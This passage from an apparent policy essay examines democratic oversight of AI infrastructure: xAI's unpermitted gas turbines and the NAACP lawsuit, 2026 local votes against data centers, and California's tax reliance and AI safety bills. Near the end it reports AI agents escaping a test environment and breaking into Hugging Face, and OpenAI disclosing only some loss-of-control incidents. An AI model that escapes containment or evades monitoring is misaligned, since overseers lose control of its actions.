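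Qiang and colleagues estimate that fine particles from the fleet cause about 4.4 premature deaths a year, more than 80% of them outside Mississippi. If emissions were actually 870 kg an hour, the same method would give about 18. Both estimates exclude asthma and the effects of ozone. They also come from a model and are spread over several states, so nobody could link a particular death in Memphis to the turbines. xAI's supporters could fairly point out that, once other pollutants are included, each unit of the fleet's electricity does about as much harm as power from the regional grid, which still burns coal. But SCR would make the turbines cleaner than the grid, and xAI already uses it on 14 of them.

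In *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, Gaffney describes a constant drone inside homes near the data center, despite a $7 million sound wall. Taylor Logsdon, who bought a house there for $79,000, told Gaffney that the family probably couldn't afford to move.

### The NAACP's lawsuit

The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), filed in April, argues that the first 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, when federal law requires a permit above 250 tons. It also cites a federal definition under which a stationary turbine may be "mounted on a vehicle for portability." The NAACP, a long-established community institution, took action that regulators had not. It could sue because it has members near the plant, including a nurse who lives less than a mile away and wears earplugs to sleep.

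Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, urged the court to protect the project, citing a $20 billion investment and thousands of jobs, according to Our Tupelo's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit*. The US Justice Department asked to join the case and end it, arguing that national security depended on the data center. A Pentagon official testified in writing that Grok was one of only four leading AI models able to support national security work. The Pentagon was also an xAI customer, with a contract worth up to $200 million.

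Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case, but on October 19, 2026 she refused to let the government end it. She wrote that Congress meant people to be able to sue even when governments decline to enforce the law, as Lin (2026) reports in *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*. On October 30 she ruled that the turbines are not mobile sources. Mississippi had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but that view did not bind the court, according to Stan (2026) in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. The ruling removes xAI's main defense, but it neither decides whether the company broke the law nor stops the turbines. Around the same time, Musk announced two more data centers for Southaven, according to Harress (2026) in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*.

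Even a defeat might cost xAI less than waiting would have. The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation. If a court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation every day, a year of fines would total about $1.2 billion. Gaffney cites an estimate that AI data centers can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. For the 495 megawatts in the complaint, that is about $5 billion to $6 billion a year in revenue, before costs. An order to shut down would hurt xAI far more than a fine, but a company that expects years of litigation still has a strong incentive to build first.

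### Secrecy in The Dalles and in Virginia

Companies have ordinary reasons to keep a site search secret. Landowners raise their prices when they learn who is buying, and competitors can infer a company's plans. These reasons mostly disappear once the company has bought the land, but the secrecy sometimes continues.

In 2021, The Oregonian newspaper asked the small city of The Dalles, Oregon, how much water Google's data centers there used. The city refused to say, calling the figures a trade secret. When the county's district attorney ordered their release, the city sued to keep them private, but it gave up the case in December 2022. Google's use had nearly tripled in five years, to 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's total. The council had approved a new water agreement with Google in November 2021, before residents could see those figures.

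The Dalles held a vote without giving residents the facts. Memphis announced its project openly, but there was nothing to vote on. Public records law eventually led to disclosure in Oregon because a newspaper spent more than a year in a legal fight. It would have helped less in Memphis, where the data center was running within months.

Such nondisclosure agreements seem to be common. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, found in 2025 that 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centers had signed them. Virginia's data center industry is unusually large, so the state can't represent the whole country, but the figure means that a nondisclosure agreement alone is weak evidence of capture.

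### Was either government captured?

The evidence from Memphis suggests that the project bypassed local officials more than xAI controlled them. The council resisted the land sale, and the county eventually required strict pollution controls. The strongest evidence that xAI did control officials is that the county tolerated unpermitted turbines for a year. Either way, residents had no real chance to refuse the project, so the mayor cannot claim that they consented to it.

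The case against Mississippi is stronger. Carpenter and Moss require evidence that policy moved away from a defined public interest, and the federal permit rules define one. The state waived those rules by letter, held that position as the number of turbines grew to 69, and then agreed in writing that nothing unlawful had happened. xAI gained a great deal from each step, but there is no proof that its pressure caused them. Officials who wanted the investment, and sincerely read the rules as they said they did, might have acted the same way. It would help to know whether Mississippi has let any other company run a large power plant on trailers for a year without a permit. If it has, the state simply has a lax rule, but if it has refused others, favoritism toward xAI would be much harder to deny.

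## The local votes against data centers in 2026

In 2026, voters in dozens of American places decided on rules for data centers or on officials who had approved one, and they nearly always voted against the industry. Memphis residents never got to vote on xAI's data center. These results are the main evidence that towns have some power when an AI company wants to build. The effect of the votes depended largely on timing. Voters could block a project if they acted before it had its approvals, but later votes mostly changed who held office or what rules the next developer would face.

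### Festus, Missouri

CRG, the development arm of the construction company Clayco, wanted to build a $6 billion data center on 360 acres in Festus, a city of 12,000 people half an hour south of St. Louis. The city administrator, Greg Camp, called the expected revenue a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity. In early March 2026, Mayor Sam Richards said he thought the opponents were a vocal minority. The city council approved rules for the project in late March, and about a week later all four council members up for reelection lost, according to KCUR's *Voters in a Missouri town ousted every incumbent council member* (2026). None of the four got more than 35% of the vote, according to Audacy's *Festus Voters Oust Councilmen Amidst Data Center Fight*.

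The winners campaigned on transparency as much as on the data center. Its opponents often cited records, obtained through a public records request, in which city officials had called them "uneducated". Brian Wehner, one of the defeated incumbents, had voted against the final ordinance, but the council had approved several earlier steps unanimously.

The election did not stop the project. Only half of the eight seats had been up for election, and another seat fell vacant in April and stayed empty for six months. In June the council voted 4–3 against holding recall elections for the mayor and three councilmen (Carbery, *Festus City Council derails recalls*). In August a judge dismissed a lawsuit over the recalls, and a majority of the council approved more annexations for the data center that month (Carbery, 2026, *Festus approves more data center-related annexations*). The council then approved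 a 2027 budget whose projected surplus depends on the data center being built (Carbery, *Rosy budget contingent on data center development*).

Opponents did get a smaller project. In June CRG (2026) presented a design that it said was well below the limits in the city's ordinance, with wider setbacks and closed-loop cooling, which reuses water. The company hoped to start construction in November. According to Carbery's *Data center summary judgment hearing set*, a residents' group was still suing the city and CRG, and the judge could decide the case without a trial at a hearing set for December 10.

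Officials lost their seats over data centers elsewhere too. In Independence, on the other side of Missouri, voters removed council members who had granted tax breaks to a data center (KCUR, 2026). In one Missouri city, almost 70% of voters chose to recall a council member over such tax breaks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Almost 70% of voters in Missouri city vote to recall council member*. Primary voters in Stokes County, North Carolina, a reliably Republican area, ousted two county commissioners who had approved a rezoning only days earlier, according to Heatmap's *Data Centers Are Already Dominating This Year's Elections*. Any council member considering a data center now has good reason to expect a difficult election. But voters need months or years to remove council members, who can approve a project in one evening.

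### Port Washington, Wisconsin

On the day of the Festus election, voters in Port Washington, a suburb of Milwaukee, took away part of their council's power to subsidize development. According to Ballotpedia, which tracks US elections, the developer Vantage was already building a $15 billion, 670-acre data center campus there for OpenAI and Oracle, and the campus was expected to need 3.5 gigawatts of electricity.

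Wisconsin cities often attract projects with a tax incremental district. The city records what the land is worth before construction. Taxes on that base value still go to the city, the schools and the county, but taxes on any increase in value pay for the project's roads, pipes and incentives until those costs are covered. Suppose a site is worth $10 million, a data center raises its value to $1 billion, and the combined tax rate is 1.5%. The city, schools and county together get $150,000 a year, as before, while $14.85 million a year goes toward the project's costs.

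Under the new rule, the city needs voters' approval for any such district with a base value or project costs of $10 million or more. The rule passed by 2,710 votes to 1,371 (66% to 34%), according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. It applies only to future districts, so it did not affect the Vantage campus, where construction was continuing in late November.

The rule also applies only to developers who want help from the city. xAI sought no tax incentives in Memphis, so a rule like Port Washington's would not have given residents a vote on Colossus. The rule covers every kind of development, so a large housing project that needs a tax incremental district now has to win a referendum too.

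### Hill County, Texas

In Hill County, a rural area south of Fort Worth, commissioners voted 3–2 for a moratorium on data centers, a temporary halt on permits or construction. Its legality was doubtful from the start because, under Dillon's Rule, Texas counties have only the powers the state gives them, and the legislature has never given them a general power to zone land. They can regulate matters such as drainage and how owners divide land into lots, but a developer that complied with those rules could argue that the county had no authority to make it wait.

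A weak moratorium can still deter a project, since a company borrowing billions of dollars may prefer a county where it does not have to sue. But the legislature could settle the matter either way when it meets in January 2027. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a statewide moratorium until lawmakers could pass restrictions (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Democrats won the state House in November but not the state Senate.

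### The November ballot

On November 3, 2026, data centers were the subject of 41 local measures in 10 states. Voters chose the side that limited data centers in 40 of them, according to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven. The outcomes differed a lot in legal force:

| Outcome | Measures | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
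| Full bans approved | 5 | No data centers |
| Partial bans approved | 12 | No large data centers, or a ban with narrow exceptions |
| Six-month moratoriums approved | 3 | A pause, all in Maine |
| Other rules approved | 5 | New zoning, a public vote or financial guarantees |
| Permissions for particular sites or projects rejected | 6 | The permission fails |
| Advisory votes against data centers | 9 | None |
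| Extra review rejected (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | No change |

Only 31 of the 40 results are binding. Many of Ohio's bans apply only to data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, about a twentieth of the turbine capacity in the NAACP's complaint against xAI. A company could still build a small data center in those towns, but not one large enough to train leading AI models.

Some of the binding votes affected particular projects. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents had collected signatures against the rezoning of four parcels for a $6 billion data center, and voters rejected all four rezonings. Voters in Boulder City, Nevada, refused to grant the new permission that data centers would have needed to build in a valley there. Voters in Janesville, Wisconsin, gave themselves the power to approve or reject any development costing more than $450 million on a former General Motors site, where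 a developer had proposed an $8 billion campus.

The industry's one win was in Harwood, where voters declined to add another review for certain developments, including data centers, but did not endorse a data center.

Voters opposed data center development by a wide margin, with 77% against it overall, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). Charter amendments in the Ohio towns of Sunbury, Pataskala, Urbana, Granville and Trenton each passed with about 70% or more. In two advisory votes in Illinois, nearly 80% of voters in Joliet told their council not to approve AI data centers, and 83% did so in Chouteau Township, according to *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026).

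Advisory votes can still influence a council. Bloomington, Illinois, adopted a six-month pause in May, and in November 77.5% of voters supported a moratorium on the largest data centers. The city has meanwhile drafted regulations for data centers, so it may limit them without banning them.

Press reports gave different totals. Ruddock wrote of votes in thirteen states, as did a social media thread quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. That thread included recall elections, which probably explains the three extra states. The same article put the number of measures at 45, using Redbud Consulting's tracker *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which still had no results for five of them. Redbud decided for itself which questions were really about data centers, so a small difference from Ballotpedia's count is unsurprising. Mahoney's "nearly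 40" looks like a rounded count.

Reports also disagreed about what counts as a ban. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists five outright bans in Ohio, while Bonatesta counts three. Bonatesta classes a ban with narrow exceptions as partial, which would account for the difference. None of these discrepancies changes the overall result, but Mahoney overstates it by saying that voters everywhere except Harwood banned construction or halted all planned facilities. That description doesn't fit the advisory votes or measures like Janesville's.

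### Which places get to vote

Opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 votes, but the towns that voted are not representative of American towns in general. A measure usually reaches the ballot because somebody has already organized against a project. More than half of November's measures began as citizen initiatives, for which residents had to gather signatures before the vote. The count excludes towns that welcomed a data center or didn't hear about one in time to vote on it.

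Less organized opponents, and those who live under less helpful rules, also fail to get a vote. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents submitted about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. A clerk in Marana, Arizona, ruled a petition of similar size invalid because it lacked legal descriptions of the land. In Independence, a judge held that residents could not force a vote on the tax breaks. Mason, Michigan, avoided a referendum on its data center rules by repealing them, and the mayor pointed out that the council could pass them again at its next meeting.

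Selection seems to explain where the votes took place better than the margins. Statewide polls, which do not depend on local petitions, also found large majorities against data centers. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new construction, close to the share that voted for several of the local bans. Most of those towns went further than a temporary ban, so they may still be somewhat more hostile to data centers than the state as a whole. In Wisconsin, 69% of voters said the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits, including 62% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats, according to MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures*.

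In Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near downtown Los Angeles, the city council rather than a petition put a permanent ban on data centers on the June ballot, and early results pointed to an easy win, as Baustin (2026) reported in *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*. The side favoring limits won all six local votes on data centers earlier in the year, including this one.

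### What voters objected to

Voters mentioned noise, water, farmland and strain on the electricity grid, but utility bills came up most often. Jamil Davis, who canvassed in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that people brought up bills and data centers almost every time. Others objected to tax breaks or, as in Festus, to how officials had made the decision. An organizer in El Paso told Ruddock that rural Texans resented officials who closed schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centers.

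Some of the opposition is to AI itself. In a national poll after the election, more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote. The poll asked about the two together, so its results don't separate concern about the technology from concern about a nearby data center. Opposition has probably also grown. In September 2025, 44% of Americans would have welcomed a data center nearby, according to Fortune (2025). The industry did far worse at the polls a year later, though a national survey and a local vote on a real proposal are hard to compare.

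### Do data centers raise electricity bills?

A new data center can raise or lower other customers' bills, depending on whether the grid has spare capacity. For example, suppose a hypothetical utility collects $1 billion a year for 10 billion kilowatt-hours, or 10 cents each, and charges everyone the same rate. A data center then adds 2 billion kilowatt-hours of annual demand. If existing plants and lines can supply it for an extra $100 million a year, the rate falls to about 9.2 cents because the data center helps pay the fixed costs. If the utility has to build plants and lines that cost $400 million a year, the rate rises to about 11.7 cents. A household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would save $83 a year in the first case and pay $167 more in the second.

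Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compared U.S. states from 2019 to 2024 and found that electricity prices tended to rise less where demand grew more. Cheap electricity attracts large users, so low prices may have caused some of the growth in demand. Most of those years also came before the current data center building boom.

More recent evidence from PJM, the grid operator for Virginia, Ohio, northern Illinois and other eastern states, supports voters' concern about electricity costs. PJM pays power plants to be available at times of peak demand. The price rose from $29 per megawatt-day to $270 for the year that began in June 2025, and the grid's independent market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of that year's cost to existing and expected data centers. That is about $139 for each of the region's 67 million people, though businesses pay part of it. The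 Virginia legislature's auditors also expected data centers to raise household bills in that state. More than half of November's measures were in PJM's territory.

Utilities can shift these costs back onto data centers by making developers pay in advance, but only if they can enforce the requirement. In Joliet, the utility ComEd wanted $587 million up front so that other customers would not pay for equipment built for the project. The developers refused, according to a local report that Miller quotes, and the two sides went to federal court.

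The worry about bills is therefore reasonable, at least where capacity is short, but a local ban is a poor remedy. Capacity prices depend on demand across a large region, so a town in Ohio that turns away a data center will pay nearly the same price if the company builds two counties away. State utility commissions have much more control over who pays. In Georgia, where voters elect the commission, Democrats campaigned on rising bills and won three of its five seats over two elections, taking control for the first time since 1996. This change in control may help Georgia households with their bills more than several local bans would.

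Noise, traffic and lost farmland are different. They mostly affect people near the site, and a local ban really does prevent them.

### The case for building, and where refused projects go

Supporters of data centers argue that towns are turning down money they will not be offered again. Loudoun County's revenue shows how large the gain can be, and a declining town with few other prospects might value it more than a rich suburb does. Construction also brings work for a year or more, and some residents at a hearing in Granite City, Illinois, supported a proposed data center because of the union jobs. A town that votes no gives up these benefits for certain to avoid problems that careful rules might have reduced. Perry, Ohio, took a middle course by requiring developers of very large data centers to give the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax incentives.

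Supporters also argue that AI companies need more computers, and that if every town refuses to host them, American companies may build abroad or fall behind. The Trump administration has made building them a priority. So far, bans are far less widespread than that. The votes of November 3 directly affected about one in a thousand of the roughly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships in the United States. But which places refuse matters more than how many, because few sites have enough land and electricity for a very large campus. A few dozen refusals near major power lines could slow construction more than hundreds elsewhere.

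A refused project may also go to a place less able to refuse it. CRG had earlier proposed a data center in St. Charles, a Missouri city several times the size of Festus, and dropped out of contention there when the city imposed a one-year moratorium. The company then proposed one in Festus. This sequence is consistent with that concern, but Festus residents organized too, and one company's record is not enough to establish a pattern. Mahoney writes that data centers are more likely to be in communities of color and traces much of the current opposition to Black-led groups in Memphis.

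Poorer towns might accept data centers willingly because they need the revenue more. But it would be unjust if developers chose them because nobody there had the time or money to run a petition. Researchers could test whether this happens by following rejected projects to their next location and comparing the two places' incomes, turnout and local organizations. A statewide rule would reduce the problem because it would protect even towns that had never organized.

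### What states and the federal government can override

States can override local bans. In November 2014, voters in Denton, Texas, banned fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas, with about 59% of the vote. Six months later, the legislature took away Texas cities' power to ban fracking, and Denton repealed its ban. In 2015, the Ohio Supreme Court also sided with the state, holding that the city of Munroe Falls could not enforce its own drilling rules against a company with a state permit. Ohio could pass a similar law for data centers, which might invalidate the new charter amendments. By contrast, New York's highest court ruled in 2014 that towns could use zoning to keep fracking out under that state's law.

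The politics are less favorable to preemption this time. Denton voted against a long-established Texas industry, whereas data centers are new almost everywhere and unpopular with both parties' voters. Several incoming state leaders want to go further than the towns. Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia and Hannah Pingree in Maine, both elected governor in November, had called for statewide pauses. In Massachusetts, where residents have proposed a statewide measure, the governor halted tax incentives for data centers until the state has protections against higher energy bills, according to Ballotpedia. Conserve Ohio, the group behind many of the local bans, wants a statewide ban on data centers above 25 megawatts but has postponed that vote until 2027. It needed more than 413,000 signatures to qualify for 2026.

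Developers can also avoid local zoning by working with a public body that is largely exempt from it. In Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, residents are fighting a data center backed by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory. The state constitution gives the university broad independence, so a township moratorium may have little legal effect on it.

The federal government has no general zoning power, but Congress could limit how towns use theirs, as it did for cell towers in 1996. Towns kept control over where towers go, but they may not ban mobile service or refuse a tower over radio emissions that meet federal standards. A similar law for data centers might let towns regulate noise while forbidding outright bans. The federal government can also offer its own land, as the Department of Energy began to do in 2025, or go to court for a company, as the Justice Department did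 for xAI in Southaven.

A Senate permitting bill that passed late in 2026 includes a provision to protect electricity customers from the cost of data centers. People in Washington briefly feared that wording senators added to the provision would exempt many data centers, but Heatmap concluded that it did not create such a loophole. The provision deals with who pays for the electricity and does not take siting decisions away from towns.

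### Power over sites and power over AI

A town that refuses a data center affects where some computers are located, but it gains no say over how a company trains its models, what it tests before release or who may use them. A model trained in Texas works just as well in an Ohio town that has banned data centers. A council could not easily use a building permit to gain that say, because courts generally expect permit conditions to address the effects of the land use. It can require quieter fans or public water figures, but a condition about safety testing would probably fail in court.

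If enough places refused data centers, companies could still run short of sites for the computers they need to train larger models, which would make training slower and more expensive. People who want more time to make AI safe might welcome the delay. But refusals are a crude way to get it, because they slow careful and careless developers alike and favor companies that already have large data centers over those that still need to build them. They could also push construction toward places with weaker rules, such as those where regulators accept turbines on trailers.

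The voters' stated reasons also limit this leverage. If most of them object to electricity bills and noise, a company can satisfy them by paying for its own power and building farther from houses, without changing its AI. That would not satisfy voters who object to AI itself, but the polls do not show how many of them there are.

The votes probably influence AI policy more through the candidates they encourage. Sherrod Brown, who won a US Senate seat in Ohio, called his opponent "the face of data centers", and Abdul El-Sayed, who won one in Michigan, said he wanted federal regulation of the industry. Ruddock cautions that statewide races are rarely decided by a single issue, and both men had many others to run on. But as senators they can vote on laws about how companies build and use AI, which the council in Festus cannot do.

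## California as host and regulator of the AI companies

Unlike a town that can only refuse a data center, California could influence how companies train and test AI, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters there and want to sell to its nearly 40 million residents. Its legislature, courts and attorney general are therefore important to the democratic oversight of AI, meaning voters' power to learn what AI developers do and to constrain it. But California also taxes the income these companies' employees earn, and its budget has come to rely on that revenue.

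### How much tax comes from technology shares

Ten large California technology companies withhold about $14 billion a year in state income tax from their employees' stock pay, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy and Taxes* (2026). That is about 13% of all income tax that employers withhold. In January, CalMatters (2026) reported a share of about 10% for 2025, up from a little over 6% three years earlier.

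Withholding brings in roughly 70% of California's income tax, so stock pay at these ten companies provides about 9% of the state's income tax. Loudoun County depends far more on data centers than California does on this stock pay, since data centers supply more than a third of the county's general fund. But the 9% excludes ordinary salaries at the ten companies, all pay at smaller AI firms, and investors' profits from selling shares.

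This revenue rises and falls with share prices because of how the state taxes stock pay. A common form is the restricted stock unit, which turns into one share on a set date. The Legislative Analyst's Office explains that the share counts as ordinary income at that day's price. Suppose an engineer receives 1,000 shares a year and pays state tax at 10%. At $200 a share, the state collects $20,000. If the price falls to $100, it collects $10,000, even though the engineer's job hasn't changed.

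Pay other than restricted stock units also seems to follow the stock market. In the last quarter of 2022, after share prices fell sharply, withholding was nearly $3 billion lower than a year earlier. Restricted stock units explained only a small part of that drop, and employment and wages had hardly changed.

Past major downturns have cut California's income tax revenue by 30% for three years, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy & Taxes Blog* (2026). The governor's May 2026 forecast put a year's income tax revenue at $146.8 billion, so a similar fall would cost the state about $44 billion a year. The budget gap would grow by perhaps half that amount, because required spending should also fall. Under the state's budget formulas, each extra dollar of revenue triggers about 50 cents of required spending, mostly on schools, and each dollar lost should roughly reverse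 that.

The official crash scenario is of similar size. Yu (2026), in *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms*, reports a forecast deficit of $15 billion a year by fiscal 2028–29, or $35 billion if the market crashes in 2027. Closing even the $15 billion gap would require a new tax larger than the high-income tax voters had just made permanent, or ending nearly every service expansion since 2019. Governor Gavin Newsom's last budget, signed in June, already relied on AI revenue to delay cuts to health care. Patients and schools therefore have a stake in AI companies' share prices.

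Stock-market listings have brought California less tax revenue than the companies' size would suggest. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 brought the state about $1 billion in one-time withholding. Facebook's in 2012 brought about $1.3 billion when it was worth roughly $104 billion, according to RTTNews' *California poised for tax windfall from SpaceX OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs*. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, so Facebook's listing yielded about 22 times as much relative to the company's value.

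Part of the difference is that Anthropic's figure covers only the first month, but pay has also changed. *California expected a tax bonanza from AI IPOs* (Stanciuc, 2026) points to stock that becomes taxable before a listing, private share sales, and wealthy owners who borrow against their shares instead of selling. *"Upside" and "downside" for May Revision estimates* (Sisney) says the governor's forecast left out the AI listings because the amounts were so uncertain.

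California can lose this revenue if companies move their engineers away. It can also lose revenue if a law makes investors value the companies less, so officials might be lenient even if no company threatens to leave. This motive should be weak for a mild law. A 1% fall in the ten companies' shares would cost the state around $140 million a year in tax on stock pay, but the expense of writing safety reports would barely affect the shares of a company worth a trillion dollars. A law that let officials stop the release of a new model could affect them a lot.

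### The veto of SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democrat who represented San Francisco in the state senate, introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage. Developers would also have had to be able to shut a model down and to get an outside audit every year, and the attorney general could have sued them over harm.

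Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047. In an August 2024 letter, OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules and warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that leaving would achieve nothing, since the bill applied to any company doing business in the state. A company that moved its engineers to Texas would indeed still have had to comply, but California would have lost the income tax on their pay.

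Anthropic asked for changes instead. Legislators made several of them, dropping a proposed new agency and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed it by a wide margin, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

In his veto message, Newsom argued that the bill judged models by their size and cost, so it could miss smaller, specialized models that were just as dangerous and give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, even when no one was using it for anything risky. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Earlier that month, he had said publicly that the bill could have a chilling effect.

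Newsom vetoed the bill, as the companies wanted, and had openly worried about the state's lead in AI. This is some evidence that the state's dependence on the companies mattered. But people who weren't responsible for the state budget also opposed the bill, including Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco's representative in Congress, and academics who feared it would discourage the free release of models. Newsom may simply have agreed with them.

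### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener drew on it for a second bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ training operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10²⁶ training operations |
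| Developers with the main duties | All developers of covered models | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Required, with a duty of reasonable care | Developer must publish a plan and follow it |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Yearly | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
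| Maximum penalty for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |

The maximum penalty for a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train fell from $100 million to $1 million. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required outside audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement shortly before the final vote.

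Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 partly on the grounds that its focus on the largest developers could create false security. That reason is hard to accept at face value because SB 53, which he signed in 2025, focuses on them even more, using the same computing threshold and adding a revenue threshold. The real obstacles were probably liability and outside control, which the companies also disliked most. Newsom could still have sincerely wanted more information from developers before the state imposed strict standards on them, and his experts broadly recommended that order.

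In August 2025 OpenAI asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice. The bill included only a much narrower version, under which the state may accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own. Anthropic endorsed the bill and pointed out that leading developers already published similar safety plans. Threats to leave the state were much less prominent than in 2024, perhaps because the bill required little that was new.

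### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later created a business under the nonprofit's control. In December 2024 it proposed loosening that control to raise more money. A charity's assets must serve its charitable purpose, so California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could object. So could the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated. After talks with both offices, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

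That September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if opposition there blocked the restructuring. The company said it had no plans to leave. In October, Bonta agreed not to oppose a revised plan. OpenAI got a conventional share structure, which made it easier to attract investors and eventually list on a stock exchange. The nonprofit kept about 26% of the business and the power to appoint its board. A safety committee kept the power to halt a model's release.

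OpenAI also promised to remain in California, and Bonta's announcement listed this among the concessions he had won. The promise doesn't safeguard the charity's assets or protect the public from dangerous models, so its inclusion is good evidence that the state worried about losing the company. It doesn't show that Bonta gave up anything in return. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he had told Bonta the company would not threaten to leave if the state sued. Moving would have been a poor way to escape Bonta anyway, because he would have kept his authority over the charity's existing assets.

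Critics think Bonta settled for too little. Under the old structure, the nonprofit was entitled to all profits above a cap on investors' returns. That claim might have been worth far more than the 26% stake, or nothing. In a letter publicized by the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, a coalition asks Bonta to commission an independent valuation before OpenAI lists its shares, and to check whether the nonprofit's leadership is independent enough to oversee its assets.

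### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on November 16, alleging that it misled the public about its safety practices and developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

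According to California's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 (reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). If so, the state learned of more than 50 incidents that the public had not heard about.

SB 53 might not have required these incidents to be reported. The law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. It also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in that exposes data and hurts nobody could fall outside both categories. Bonta's main claims instead rest on the state's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which predate modern AI.

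The state is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation per defendant, the total would be only $400,000, but other ways of counting could produce a much larger sum. The requests that could seriously affect OpenAI are for orders to change its practices and surrender profits from the alleged violations.

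OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, and that it wanted practical standards for the whole industry. No concession to OpenAI had emerged by early December.

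This suit suggests that dependence doesn't simply prevent California from acting. Bonta sued one of the state's most valuable companies while it was preparing for a listing that could bring in a lot of tax. Two days later, the Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026) warned that an AI stock crash would produce severe shortfalls. But Californians elect the attorney general separately, and he doesn't have to write a budget. Fiscal pressure should affect the governor more, and the governor did block the strictest rules.

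### Why a hub might regulate better

The presence of AI companies in California may instead help the state oversee them. Its officials can consult researchers at Stanford and Berkeley, and local reporters know people at the companies. In 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter urging Newsom to approve SB 1047. Only one other state, Delaware, had comparable power over OpenAI's restructuring. San Francisco voters also elected the legislator who wrote both safety bills, although many of their neighbors worked for the companies he wanted to regulate.

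Some of this expertise is not independent. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had founded an AI startup, publicly opposed SB 1047 and then helped lead Newsom's expert group, though that group's report made SB 53 possible. The Hugging Face case also only partly supports the hub explanation. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in themselves, so the state didn't need a local whistleblower to learn of it. Finding out about the rest required legal powers, but large states with few AI companies also have consumer protection laws and subpoenas.

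In November 2026 Wiener won Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress, defeating San Francisco supervisor Connie Chan, whom Pelosi had endorsed, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). Zhou and Gilman (2026) report in *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole* that campaign filings show at least $18 million spent to back him and $5 million to back Chan. The result is weak evidence of what voters thought of his AI bills, since he was also well known for laws that encourage housing construction, but it shows that a politician can try to regulate San Francisco's leading industry and still win there. In Congress he will be able to vote on attempts to override state AI laws, including his own, but California's legislature loses its main author of AI safety bills.

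### Evidence that could separate the explanations

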